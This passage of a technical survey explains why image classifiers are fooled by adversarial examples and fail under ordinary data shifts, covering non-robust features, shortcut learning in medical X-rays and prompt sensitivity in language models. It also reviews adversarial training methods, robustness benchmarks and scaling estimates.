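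In a simple model, Sutton and colleagues also show that high accuracy, vulnerability and resistance to noise can occur together. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls are slightly apart. If the centres are 0.2 apart in 3,072 dimensions and points are spread evenly, their formulas give these results for a flat boundary halfway between the centres:

- It misclassifies at most 1 point in 10 million.
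- All but 1 point in 10 million can be pushed to the wrong side by a change of length 0.2.
- A random change of up to that length causes an error with a probability of at most about 2 in 100,000.

Small changes are enough because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so almost every point is on the correct side of the boundary but near it.

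Noise is therefore a poor way to test robustness or train for it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with every pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε. It still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for the network trained without noise. Sutton and colleagues likewise found that training CIFAR-10 networks with large noise reduced their accuracy considerably but did not make them much less vulnerable.

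This theorem assumes that the boundary is close. Explaining why it is close requires looking at what the network learned.

### Directions the training data never use

Melamed and colleagues found one possible reason in the training procedure. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are almost always black, which means an input value of 0. Training changes each weight of a first-layer unit in proportion to the matching input value, so the weights attached to an always-black pixel keep the random values they had before training. Those values did no harm on the training images, but they affect the network's output when an attacker brightens the corners.

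The same happens when the data avoid a combination of pixels instead of a single one. Melamed and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer of m units, trained on data that lie exactly in a flat subspace of the d-dimensional input space. The data use d − ℓ directions and leave ℓ directions unused. Every weight update is a combination of training inputs, so it stays within the subspace, and the part of the weights that points along unused directions remains random. If k of the m units are active for an input, then the gradient of the output along the unused directions very probably has a length of at least

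√(kℓ / 2md)

This is about 0.49 when there are 3,072 inputs, the data use 98 directions and half the units are active. A second theorem shows that, under stricter conditions, a change along the directions the data don't use reverses the network's answer, and that the same direction works for many inputs. Starting with smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, makes the networks in this setting more resistant to such changes.

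These results assume that only the first layer is trained and that the data lie exactly in a flat subspace, which real images do not. The second theorem also requires at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d) unused directions, which allows no more than eight hidden units for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images. Its guarantee is loose even at that size. Suppose the input values are around 1, giving the image a length of about 55, and the network has a score of 5, or a probability of 99.3%. If a quarter of the units are active and count against the answer, the theorem guarantees a successful change with a length of at most about 230, which is longer than the image. The theorem describes how the required change scales with the number of inputs, but does not show that a small change is enough for a network of practical size.

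Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, which is also hard to explain with the leftover weights. Those weights are random, so two networks with different starting weights should be sensitive to different changes along the unused directions.

### Patterns that are predictive but easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues attribute this fragility to the data. They argue that images contain faint patterns that really predict the label, and that networks learn these patterns because training optimizes only for accuracy.

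"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker adds to each input x the change δ, within the attacker's budget, that makes y·f(x + δ) as small as possible. A useful feature that fails this test is a non-robust feature.

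An invented example shows why training would favour one. Suppose a classifier measures ear shape, which averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs with a standard deviation of 1. It also measures a faint texture, which averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs with a standard deviation of 0.05, independently of ear shape. Ear shape alone gives the right answer 84% of the time, texture alone 98%, and the best combination nearly 99%. That combination is

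score = ear shape + 40 · texture

A typical cat scores 1 + 4 = 5. An attacker who lowers the texture by 0.2 changes this to 1 − 4 = −3, and the classifier outputs "dog". The same change to the ear shape would lower the score only to 4.8. The large weight on the faint texture makes the classifier more accurate on unaltered images, so it is not a training mistake.

This gives the reason missing from the linear explanation. Ilyas and colleagues prove a related result for two classes with normal distributions. In their setting, vulnerability arises because the attacker measures the size of a change by the ℓ2 norm, which does not match how the data vary. A change that is tiny in the ℓ2 norm can be large compared with the natural variation of a pattern.

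### Removing the faint patterns

If non-robust features cause the weakness, a network trained on images without them should be more robust, even with ordinary training. To remove them, Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network, meaning one trained on inputs perturbed to raise its error as far as possible. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took another image at random, altered it until it produced nearly the same activations as the first in the network's second-to-last layer, and gave it the first image's label. The altered image contained the features that the robust network used, while its other features came from an unrelated image and did not reliably predict the label.

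They trained a new network on these rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
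| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20% at the smaller budget, so the data must affect robustness. The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with robust accuracy of 2.0% for a network trained on rebuilt images and 61.6% for an adversarially trained one.

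Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to non-robust features that the first rebuilding did not remove. They used the network trained on rebuilt images to rebuild the images a second time, and the new images resembled those made with a standard network. This suggests that the network had gone back to relying on the non-robust features that remained.

### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment of Ilyas and colleagues tests the opposite prediction, that non-robust features alone should be enough to learn from. They altered each training image with projected gradient descent, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. They then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled.

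In one version, the wrong class was chosen at random, so the visible content had almost no connection with the label. A new network trained on this set correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figure was 87.9%.

The altered images may have contained some visible trace of the new class, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain a little of the test accuracy. Their other version of the experiment guards against this by labelling every image as the next class on the list, so that all cats become "deer" and all dogs become "frog". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call a real cat a deer and get nearly every test image wrong. Instead, the trained network gave the true label for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted label for only 16.2%. When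 the researchers used an adversarially trained network to alter the images, the network trained on them gave the true label for 5.8% of test images and the shifted label for 65.5%.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the two CIFAR-10 versions with their own networks and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. These results are hard to explain if adversarial changes exploit only accidents of training, because a network that has learned only another network's accidents should not recognise real cats. The results also count against Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin's older proposal that adversarial examples are due to overfitting, because overfitted patterns would not help on new images.

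The results establish less about the patterns themselves. Ang Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that non-robust features are useful only when a network learns from labels, not in other kinds of training. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises this objection and also identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks outperform standard ones. It argues that non-robust features mislead the standard networks on those images. A pattern can be useful on average without being reliable for every image. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the account to medical image classifiers.

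### Why adversarial examples transfer

Goodfellow et al. and Ilyas et al. give related explanations of transfer. According to Goodfellow et al., different networks all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data, and that classifier's weights are similar whichever sample of the data is used. They found that when a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified an altered digit, the two models chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. When the maxout network and a less linear network with stored patterns were both wrong, they agreed only 54.3% of the time.

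Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks share non-robust features because these features are properties of the data. To test this, they trained five architectures on the shifted-label images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that then scored highest on the original test set were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This can explain why adversarial examples transfer much better between some pairs of networks than others, which linearity in general does not explain.

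### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

In a 2019 reply to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't exploit useful patterns. His attack changes an image so that the target network misclassifies it, but a group of other networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, still classifies it correctly. If the change worked by adding a pattern typical of another class, the other networks would respond to it too.

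Nakkiran then used these images for the wrong-label experiment, and a network trained on them did not learn to classify real images. Crawford and colleagues confirmed this. Test accuracy fell to about the level of guessing, from 62.0% to 11.3% with random labels and from 33.4% to 7.8% with shifted labels. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases and claimed only that useful non-robust features are sufficient to make networks vulnerable.

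Crawford and colleagues call these cases adversarial bugs and measured how common they are. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights. They compared the four networks' average output on the original image and on the altered one. They scaled the difference so that 0 means no difference and 1 means a difference as large as that between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network, and a score near 1 indicates that the alteration added features of the other class. The table gives results for a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.

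| ℓ∞ budget | Accuracy under attack | Successful adversarial examples scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks at the smallest budget were close to being bugs, but almost none were at the standard budget of 8/255. Bugs apparently require a smaller change than reversing a predictive pattern does, but an attack that follows the gradient usually exploits predictive patterns once the budget is large enough.

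The two kinds also differ in other tests. Crawford and colleagues applied small rotations, crops, flips and colour changes to altered images. The network kept its wrong label for 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples, but returned to the correct label for 85.7% of examples constructed as bugs. Bugs also lie where the loss changes sharply. A training method that favours flatter regions of the loss reduced the share of near-bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average change needed to exploit the predictive patterns stayed at about three brightness steps.

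The measurement depends on the assumption that whatever fools several similar networks is a feature of the data, so a quirk common to all ResNet-50s would also count as a feature. Crawford and colleagues note that the two kinds probably form a continuum, so the cut-off at 0.1 is a convenience.

### Do people respond to the same changes?

If adversarial changes contain real information about a class, people might respond to them slightly. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, then showed each photograph to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more errors on these than on photographs with the same pattern of changes added upside down. The changes were large, up to 32 brightness steps.

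In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people adversarial images and asked them to guess the machine's answer from a set of options. People chose the machine's label more often than chance. Marin Dujmović and colleagues re-examined this result in 2020 and found that agreement was weak and depended heavily on the choice of images and alternative labels. Guessing a machine's answer is also different from making the machine's mistake, since someone can see why a pattern might suggest a baseball without taking it for one.

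In 2023, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. People could take as long as they wanted. They picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two brightness steps. The effect was small and could arise without anyone mistaking the photograph for a cat. People therefore share a little of the networks' sensitivity, but changes of the same size can reduce an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero.

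### Which explanations fit together

The arithmetic of small effects and the account based on non-robust features complement each other. Non-robust features are faint predictive patterns, which explain why training spreads weight over many input values. The arithmetic explains how a tiny change to each value can reverse those patterns. The theorem about random noise is consistent with any of the accounts, because it depends on the distance to the boundary and not on what caused it.

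Sotoudeh and Thakur's measurements contradict the strong claim that networks are linear between an image and its adversarial version. Fairly robust networks also exist, which conflicts with the strong claim that geometry makes the observed level of fragility unavoidable.

The unused-direction and non-robust-feature accounts conflict only if each is meant to explain all adversarial examples. A change along a direction that no real image uses contains no information about any class, so it could not have taught a network to recognise 43.7% of real test images. It could, however, cause errors specific to one network, like those that Nakkiran constructed. This is unsettled because Crawford and colleagues link such errors to sharp changes in the loss and did not test for unused directions. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause inside the network,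 the overlap of features within a layer, which could act alongside non-robust features in the data.

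## Failures under ordinary changes in the data

Ordinary changes in the data can lower a network's accuracy far below its test score, even when no attacker is searching for a change that causes an error. Such changes occur, for instance, when a hospital buys a new scanner or a user words a question differently.

### Test sets collected a second time

One of the mildest shifts is a new test set built with the original procedure. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a set of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and one of 10,000 for ImageNet. For ImageNet, they took new photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, as the original team had, and kept the upload dates similar. They then gave paid online workers the original instructions for selecting photographs that matched their label.

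Every network scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop.

An obvious suspicion was that researchers had tuned their networks to the old test images by reusing them for a decade. The newest networks should then have lost the most, but they tended to lose the least. On ImageNet, the results closely followed a straight line:

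new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2 points

The ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost restore the old scores by keeping only the easiest candidates.

A statistical bias had made the new images harder. Recht and colleagues matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who accept an image's label, but they estimated this share from only about ten votes per image. Suppose workers accept the label of a clear image 90% of the time and that of an unclear image 50% of the time. If 80% of the new candidates are unclear, a new image that gets eight votes out of ten has a 48% chance of being unclear. If earlier filtering has left only 10% of the old images unclear, an old image with the same eight votes has a 2% chance.

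Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, collected 40 votes per image and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 points lost remained unexplained. A small difference in filtering therefore accounted for about eight points of the drop, and the networks generalised to new photographs better than it first seemed.

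Newer networks lose less accuracy when the data changes. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large networks by training a simple linear classifier on the output of each. The table shows some of its results, including those on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unexpected places.

| Network | ImageNet | Recollected ImageNet | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
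| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| Franca | 84.8% | 75.3% | 54.5% |

On the recollected images, the drop in accuracy ranges from 7.0 points for DINOv3 to 9.5 for Franca. The line from 2019 predicts 77.9% for DINOv3, 3.5 points too low. This comparison is rough because no network in 2019 was accurate enough to test the line in that range.

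### Blur, compression and one-pixel shifts

ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, adds noise, blur, weather effects and compression to the ImageNet test images at five strengths. A standard ResNet-50 of that time classified about 76% of the clean images correctly but only about 39% of the corrupted ones, roughly half its clean accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) ranked 326 image classifiers on nine qualities, and the top-ranked network, EVA02-B/14, kept 81% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet-C.

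Vision-language models also cope with many common corruptions, and *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests that this is because their training images already contain them. The corruptions that still cause errors are hard to predict by eye. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, applied 49 kinds of change to the images in 869 multiple-choice questions. On average across nine models with public weights, strongly reducing the brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while mild glass blur, which rearranges pixels locally and is barely visible, lowered it by 8.1 points.

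The most harmful change was strong upsampling, which alters the image's resolution. It lowered one model's score by 34 points and, on average, removed about two thirds of the benefit of having an image. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of mild changes lowered the score by at most one point. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the harmful changes disturb the small patches into which these models divide an image, but did not test this.

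Many systems take the output of a single large vision network as their input, so a weakness in that network can affect all of them. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested six such networks from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of ordinary image edit, including JPEG compression and changes in contrast. They judged the networks generally non-robust and found that the edits also reduced the accuracy of classifiers that used the networks' output.

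Even shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change a network's output, because many layers compute values only at regular intervals. For example, a layer that keeps every second value from a row of brightness values 0, 1, 0, 1 keeps 0 and 0. After a shift of one pixel, it keeps 1 and 1.

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that one fixed, imperceptible change fooled the networks of the time in 30% of cases. But each test image was shrunk and placed in a larger frame, a format those networks had not been trained on.

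In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) used a more realistic test that imitates a slight turn of the camera. They cropped a square from a larger photograph, then shifted the crop so that part of the scene disappeared at one edge and a little more appeared at the opposite edge. The table shows how often the network's label stayed the same for a random shift and for the most harmful shift of each size.

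| Network | 1 pixel, random | 1 pixel, worst | 9 pixels, random | 9 pixels, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4% | 85.4% | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| DINOv2 | 97.6% | 93.5% | 95.9% | 84.2% |

Shifman and Weiss also report that in the best networks, a one-pixel shift significantly changes the internal representation of about 40% of images. That figure comes from a stricter test, in which the representation counts as changed if the image's closest match among 1,300 images of the same class changes.

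One proposed remedy needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of a photograph and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. Two slightly shifted photographs contain almost the same crops, so the rule usually selects the same one for both. With this rule, DINOv2 kept its label under the worst one-pixel shift for 98.7% of images, but its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

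### Objects in unusual poses

In 2019, Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, and found that an ImageNet classifier misclassified them in 97% of possible poses. Collecting photographs of the poses missing from the training data would be difficult. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) notes that the best networks had already been trained on as many as 300 million images, so a useful set of new photographs would have to be very large.

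*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) found that people excelled at this task, while GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and several image classifiers, but not Gemini 1.5, were systematically brittle. When people saw the images only briefly, their performance dropped to the level of the networks, which suggests that recognising a strange pose takes extra processing.

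Networks lost 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet in 2019, while PEcore and DINOv3 lose about nine. ObjectNet covers only some of the ImageNet classes, so scores on the two datasets are not strictly comparable. Orientation still affects vision-language models. In Saxena and colleagues' test, turning the image upside down lowered the models' scores by 10.3 points on average, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 strongest corruptions caused. Part of this loss may be unavoidable, because a flip can change the correct answer to a question about positions.

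### How a network comes to rely on a shortcut

A network can also fail on sharp, upright images if it has learned a shortcut. Suppose every ill patient in the training data had an X-ray at hospital A and every healthy one at hospital B, and each hospital's scanner leaves its own mark in the corner. The mark has the value +1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones. The real sign of disease is a cloudy area in the lung, but it is often faint, so its value averages only +0.3 for ill patients and −0.3 for healthy ones. The network multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results.

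Both weights start at zero, so the network gives every patient a probability of 0.5. The gradient for the mark then has a size of 0.5 and the gradient for the lung 0.15, so training raises the weight on the mark more than three times as fast. When that weight reaches 4, the mark alone gives the correct class a probability p of 0.98. Both gradients contain the factor 1 − p, which has now shrunk from 0.5 to 0.018, so training becomes very slow before the network has learned much about lungs.

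Test images from the same two hospitals have the same marks, so the network is right almost every time. The error appears only in images where the marks no longer match who is ill. If a third hospital's scanner left hospital A's mark on every image, the network would classify nearly every patient there as ill.

A shortcut can be plainly visible, unlike many non-robust features. In photographs it is often the background, such as the grass that cows usually stand on. Hesse and colleagues measured how much networks rely on the background by replacing it with backgrounds from other classes. On their scale, where 1 means that a network ignores the background, their five top-ranked networks scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

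### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

John Zech and colleagues documented a real case of such a failure in 2018. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

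The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana University. A separate network correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai X-rays.

Knowing which hospital an image came from is nearly enough to get a good score. About 92% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20% of the images without pneumonia. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai image more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image would therefore have an AUC of (1 + 0.92 − 0.20) / 2, or 0.86.

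The fall in Indiana could still have had other causes, such as different patients or different labelling. Zech and colleagues therefore selected training images so that only the pneumonia rates differed. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network performed about as well in Indiana as on its own hospitals' images. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network scored higher on its own hospitals' images but not on Indiana's. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. However, only three of the study's five comparisons between hospitals showed a significant drop in performance.

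During the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so an image's source predicted its label almost perfectly. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee trained networks on such data and in 2021 reported an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections, but only about 0.70 to 0.76 on images from elsewhere. Using attributions and artificially altered images, they traced the outputs partly to the letters that mark a patient's left or right side and to the position of the shoulders. The problem persisted when both collections came from the same region of Spain.

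### Equal scores, different networks

Many different settings of a network's weights sometimes fit the training and test data equally well, and the one the network ends up with depends on chance. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in 2020.

In one experiment, 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. Their accuracy on clean test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On severely pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The sampling error for a score near 20% on 50,000 images is below 0.2 points, too small to explain the variation among the copies.

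D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in networks that detect diabetic eye disease. The results varied more from seed to seed on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. An ordinary test set cannot help a developer choose between such networks. Labelled data from the new conditions could, but they may not exist when the developer has to choose.

### Robustness or wider coverage?

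Most of the newer networks that lose less accuracy under natural shifts were trained on very large collections of images from the web. They may be better at handling unfamiliar images, or their training data may have included more images like the ones in the tests.

Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) searched a web collection used for training and easily found images with the same noise, blur and compression as ImageNet-C. A network can therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it saw similar distortions in training. They designed six distortions that are unlikely to occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture from many tiny unrelated pictures (mosaic) or covering it with pieces of other images (stickers). A large network pre-trained on two billion web images classified 99.8% of the clean images correctly into 16 broad classes, but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the images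 with stickers. After training on the distortions, it classified 80.6% of the mosaics and 67.4% of the images with stickers correctly, so most of these images still contained enough information to identify the class.

Other results from the same study support the view that networks have improved. Li and colleagues showed the distorted images to 19 people for 2.5 seconds each, and the best networks matched or outperformed the best person on most distortions. Networks and people often made mistakes on different images, so they did the task in different ways.

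Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested the coverage explanation more directly by controlling CLIP's training data. When they trained it on natural photographs, without drawings or other artistic renditions, it lost much of its success on them. Hesse and colleagues counter that vision-language models handle changes of style better than other networks trained on similarly large collections, but collections of equal size can differ in how many drawings they contain.

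Coverage therefore seems to explain much, but probably not all, of the progress. Wider coverage helps when a network is used on images like those on the web, but it helps less with images from a scanner that no one has used before.

### Changes in wording

A similar shift occurs for language models when people phrase or format the same question differently. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation between fields. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by as much as 76 points between two formats.

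Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. In 2025, Andong Hua and colleagues tested newer models with 12 prompt templates and found that rigid scoring rules often marked correct answers wrong because they were in an unexpected form. When a language model judged the answers by their meaning, scores varied much less between templates.

Irrelevant information in a problem can make a model's answer wrong. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models on school arithmetic problems with an added statement that sounded relevant but did not affect the solution, for example that some of the fruit being counted was smaller than average. Accuracy fell from about 95% on the original problems to 63% for GPT-4o and 77% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Such statements might mislead some people too.

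Even an obviously unrelated sentence can make a model less accurate. In 2025, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding remarks such as a fact about how much cats sleep to mathematics problems roughly tripled the initially low error rate of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They had searched for sentences that caused errors, so this result overstates the effect of a random remark.

Newer models have since replaced all of these and may be less sensitive. For models that also process images, *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that benchmarks rarely vary the wording systematically, which makes it hard to tell whether the models can handle ordinary paraphrases.

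### Does progress on one kind of failure help with the other?

Accuracy under distribution shift is an average over inputs from a new source, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst change to each input. In Shifman and Weiss's results, a random nine-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for about 4% of images, and the worst nine-pixel shift changed it for about 16%. The gap is much wider for small changes to individual pixels, because an attacker can choose from far more such changes.

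Hesse and colleagues compared groups of similar networks to see which training methods help with which problem. The table gives the share of clean accuracy that the networks kept. The last column covers sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style.

| Change in training | Under attack | Corrupted images | Changes of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| From standard to adversarial training | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.60 → 0.63 |
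| From ImageNet to the larger ImageNet-21k (transformers) | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.69 |
| From standard to vision-language training | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.62 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 1.00 |

Adversarial training greatly improved resistance to attack, but its effects on resistance to corruptions and changes of style were too small to be statistically reliable. Vision-language training and more training data helped with changes of style, and there is weak evidence that they made the networks easier to attack. Across all 326 networks, Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to attack and resistance to either corruptions or changes of style. They used simpler attacks than AutoAttack for the main results, but a check with AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions.

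## Training networks to resist perturbations

Adversarial training uses an attack during training to lower the loss on the highest-loss images that the attack can find near the training images, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss on the training images themselves. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks this way before Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017.

### One training step

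Let θ stand for all the weights, f for the network and L for the loss. Adversarial training looks for the weights that achieve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. The training program approximates the inner maximum with projected gradient descent. With the settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used for CIFAR-10, a basic training step looks like this:

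1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled images.
2. Attack the current network on each image with ten steps of projected gradient descent, using a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
4. Hold the altered images fixed, compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

The weights have now changed, so the next batch needs a new attack. Step 4 can ignore how the worst perturbation depends on the weights. By a theorem of John Danskin, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst input, provided the attack has found that input.

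Bartoldson and colleagues use a variant called TRADES. Its training loss is the loss on the clean images plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and altered versions. Raising the penalty's weight makes the network more robust but usually somewhat less accurate on clean images.

This training changes which features the invented cat-and-dog classifier uses. The faint texture averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, so an attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 can give a typical cat the texture of a typical dog. Relying on texture now raises the loss, so training reduces its weight to zero and the classifier uses only ear shape. Its accuracy without an attack falls from nearly 99% to 84%, but its accuracy under attack rises from 8% to 79%.

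### High cost and late decline

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Replacing the ten steps with one saves most of this computation, but training can fail suddenly. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a one-step method called N-FGSM almost matched ten-step training on CIFAR-100 at the smallest of four perturbation budgets, with 22.7% robust accuracy compared with 23.8%. At the largest budget, N-FGSM's accuracy fell to 0.00%, while ten-step training kept 4.13%. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network's loss becomes curved in a way that stops single-step attacks from causing errors, but attacks with several steps still succeed.

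Ten-step training has a problem that develops more slowly. In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, while it keeps rising on the training images. The network learns to resist changes to its training images in ways that do not carry over to new ones. Researchers have not settled why this happens so much more than in ordinary training, but a shortage of data is probably part of the reason. In 2018, Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues constructed a problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values.

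Developers therefore stop training early, average the weights over many updates, and add synthetic images from generative models to the training data. In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on lower-quality synthetic images overfitted sooner.

### The best results so far

The table shows five networks from the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, as it stood in April 2026.

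| Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Best of March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.58% | 66.56% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The 2024 network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

MeanSparse is an operation added after training that suppresses small variations of a unit's activation around its average. *VanillaBench* ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack alone, which puts MeanSparse first at 75.28%. RobustBench uses the result of the strongest known attack on each network, and an attack fitted to MeanSparse reduces its robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network it was meant to improve. The order also reverses on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench lists MeanSparse at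 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% under a fitted attack, behind an older network at 42.66%.

For ImageNet at 4/255, VanillaBench lists a Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse as the most robust network, with 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy was again measured with AutoAttack. Attacks fitted to the MeanSparse networks on CIFAR lowered their robust accuracy by two to three points, so the true robust accuracy on ImageNet may also be a little lower.

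Progress on this ranking has almost stopped. Its newest entries date from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on CIFAR-10.

### How much would more computing power help?

Bartoldson and colleagues set their record by working out how best to spend computing power. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, then fitted formulas to the results. For perfect synthetic images, their main formula is

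loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become.

The fit showed that earlier record holders had trained overly large networks on too few images. With the same computing power as the previous record, a network with less than a third as many weights reached 71.59%, up from 70.69%. Training the network that reached 73.71% took more computing power and 300 million synthetic images.

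The same formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. That is up to a billion times as many as the record network needed, which was a little over 10²¹. Extrapolating this far is uncertain, but even if the estimate is far off, scaling alone could not practically reach that level.

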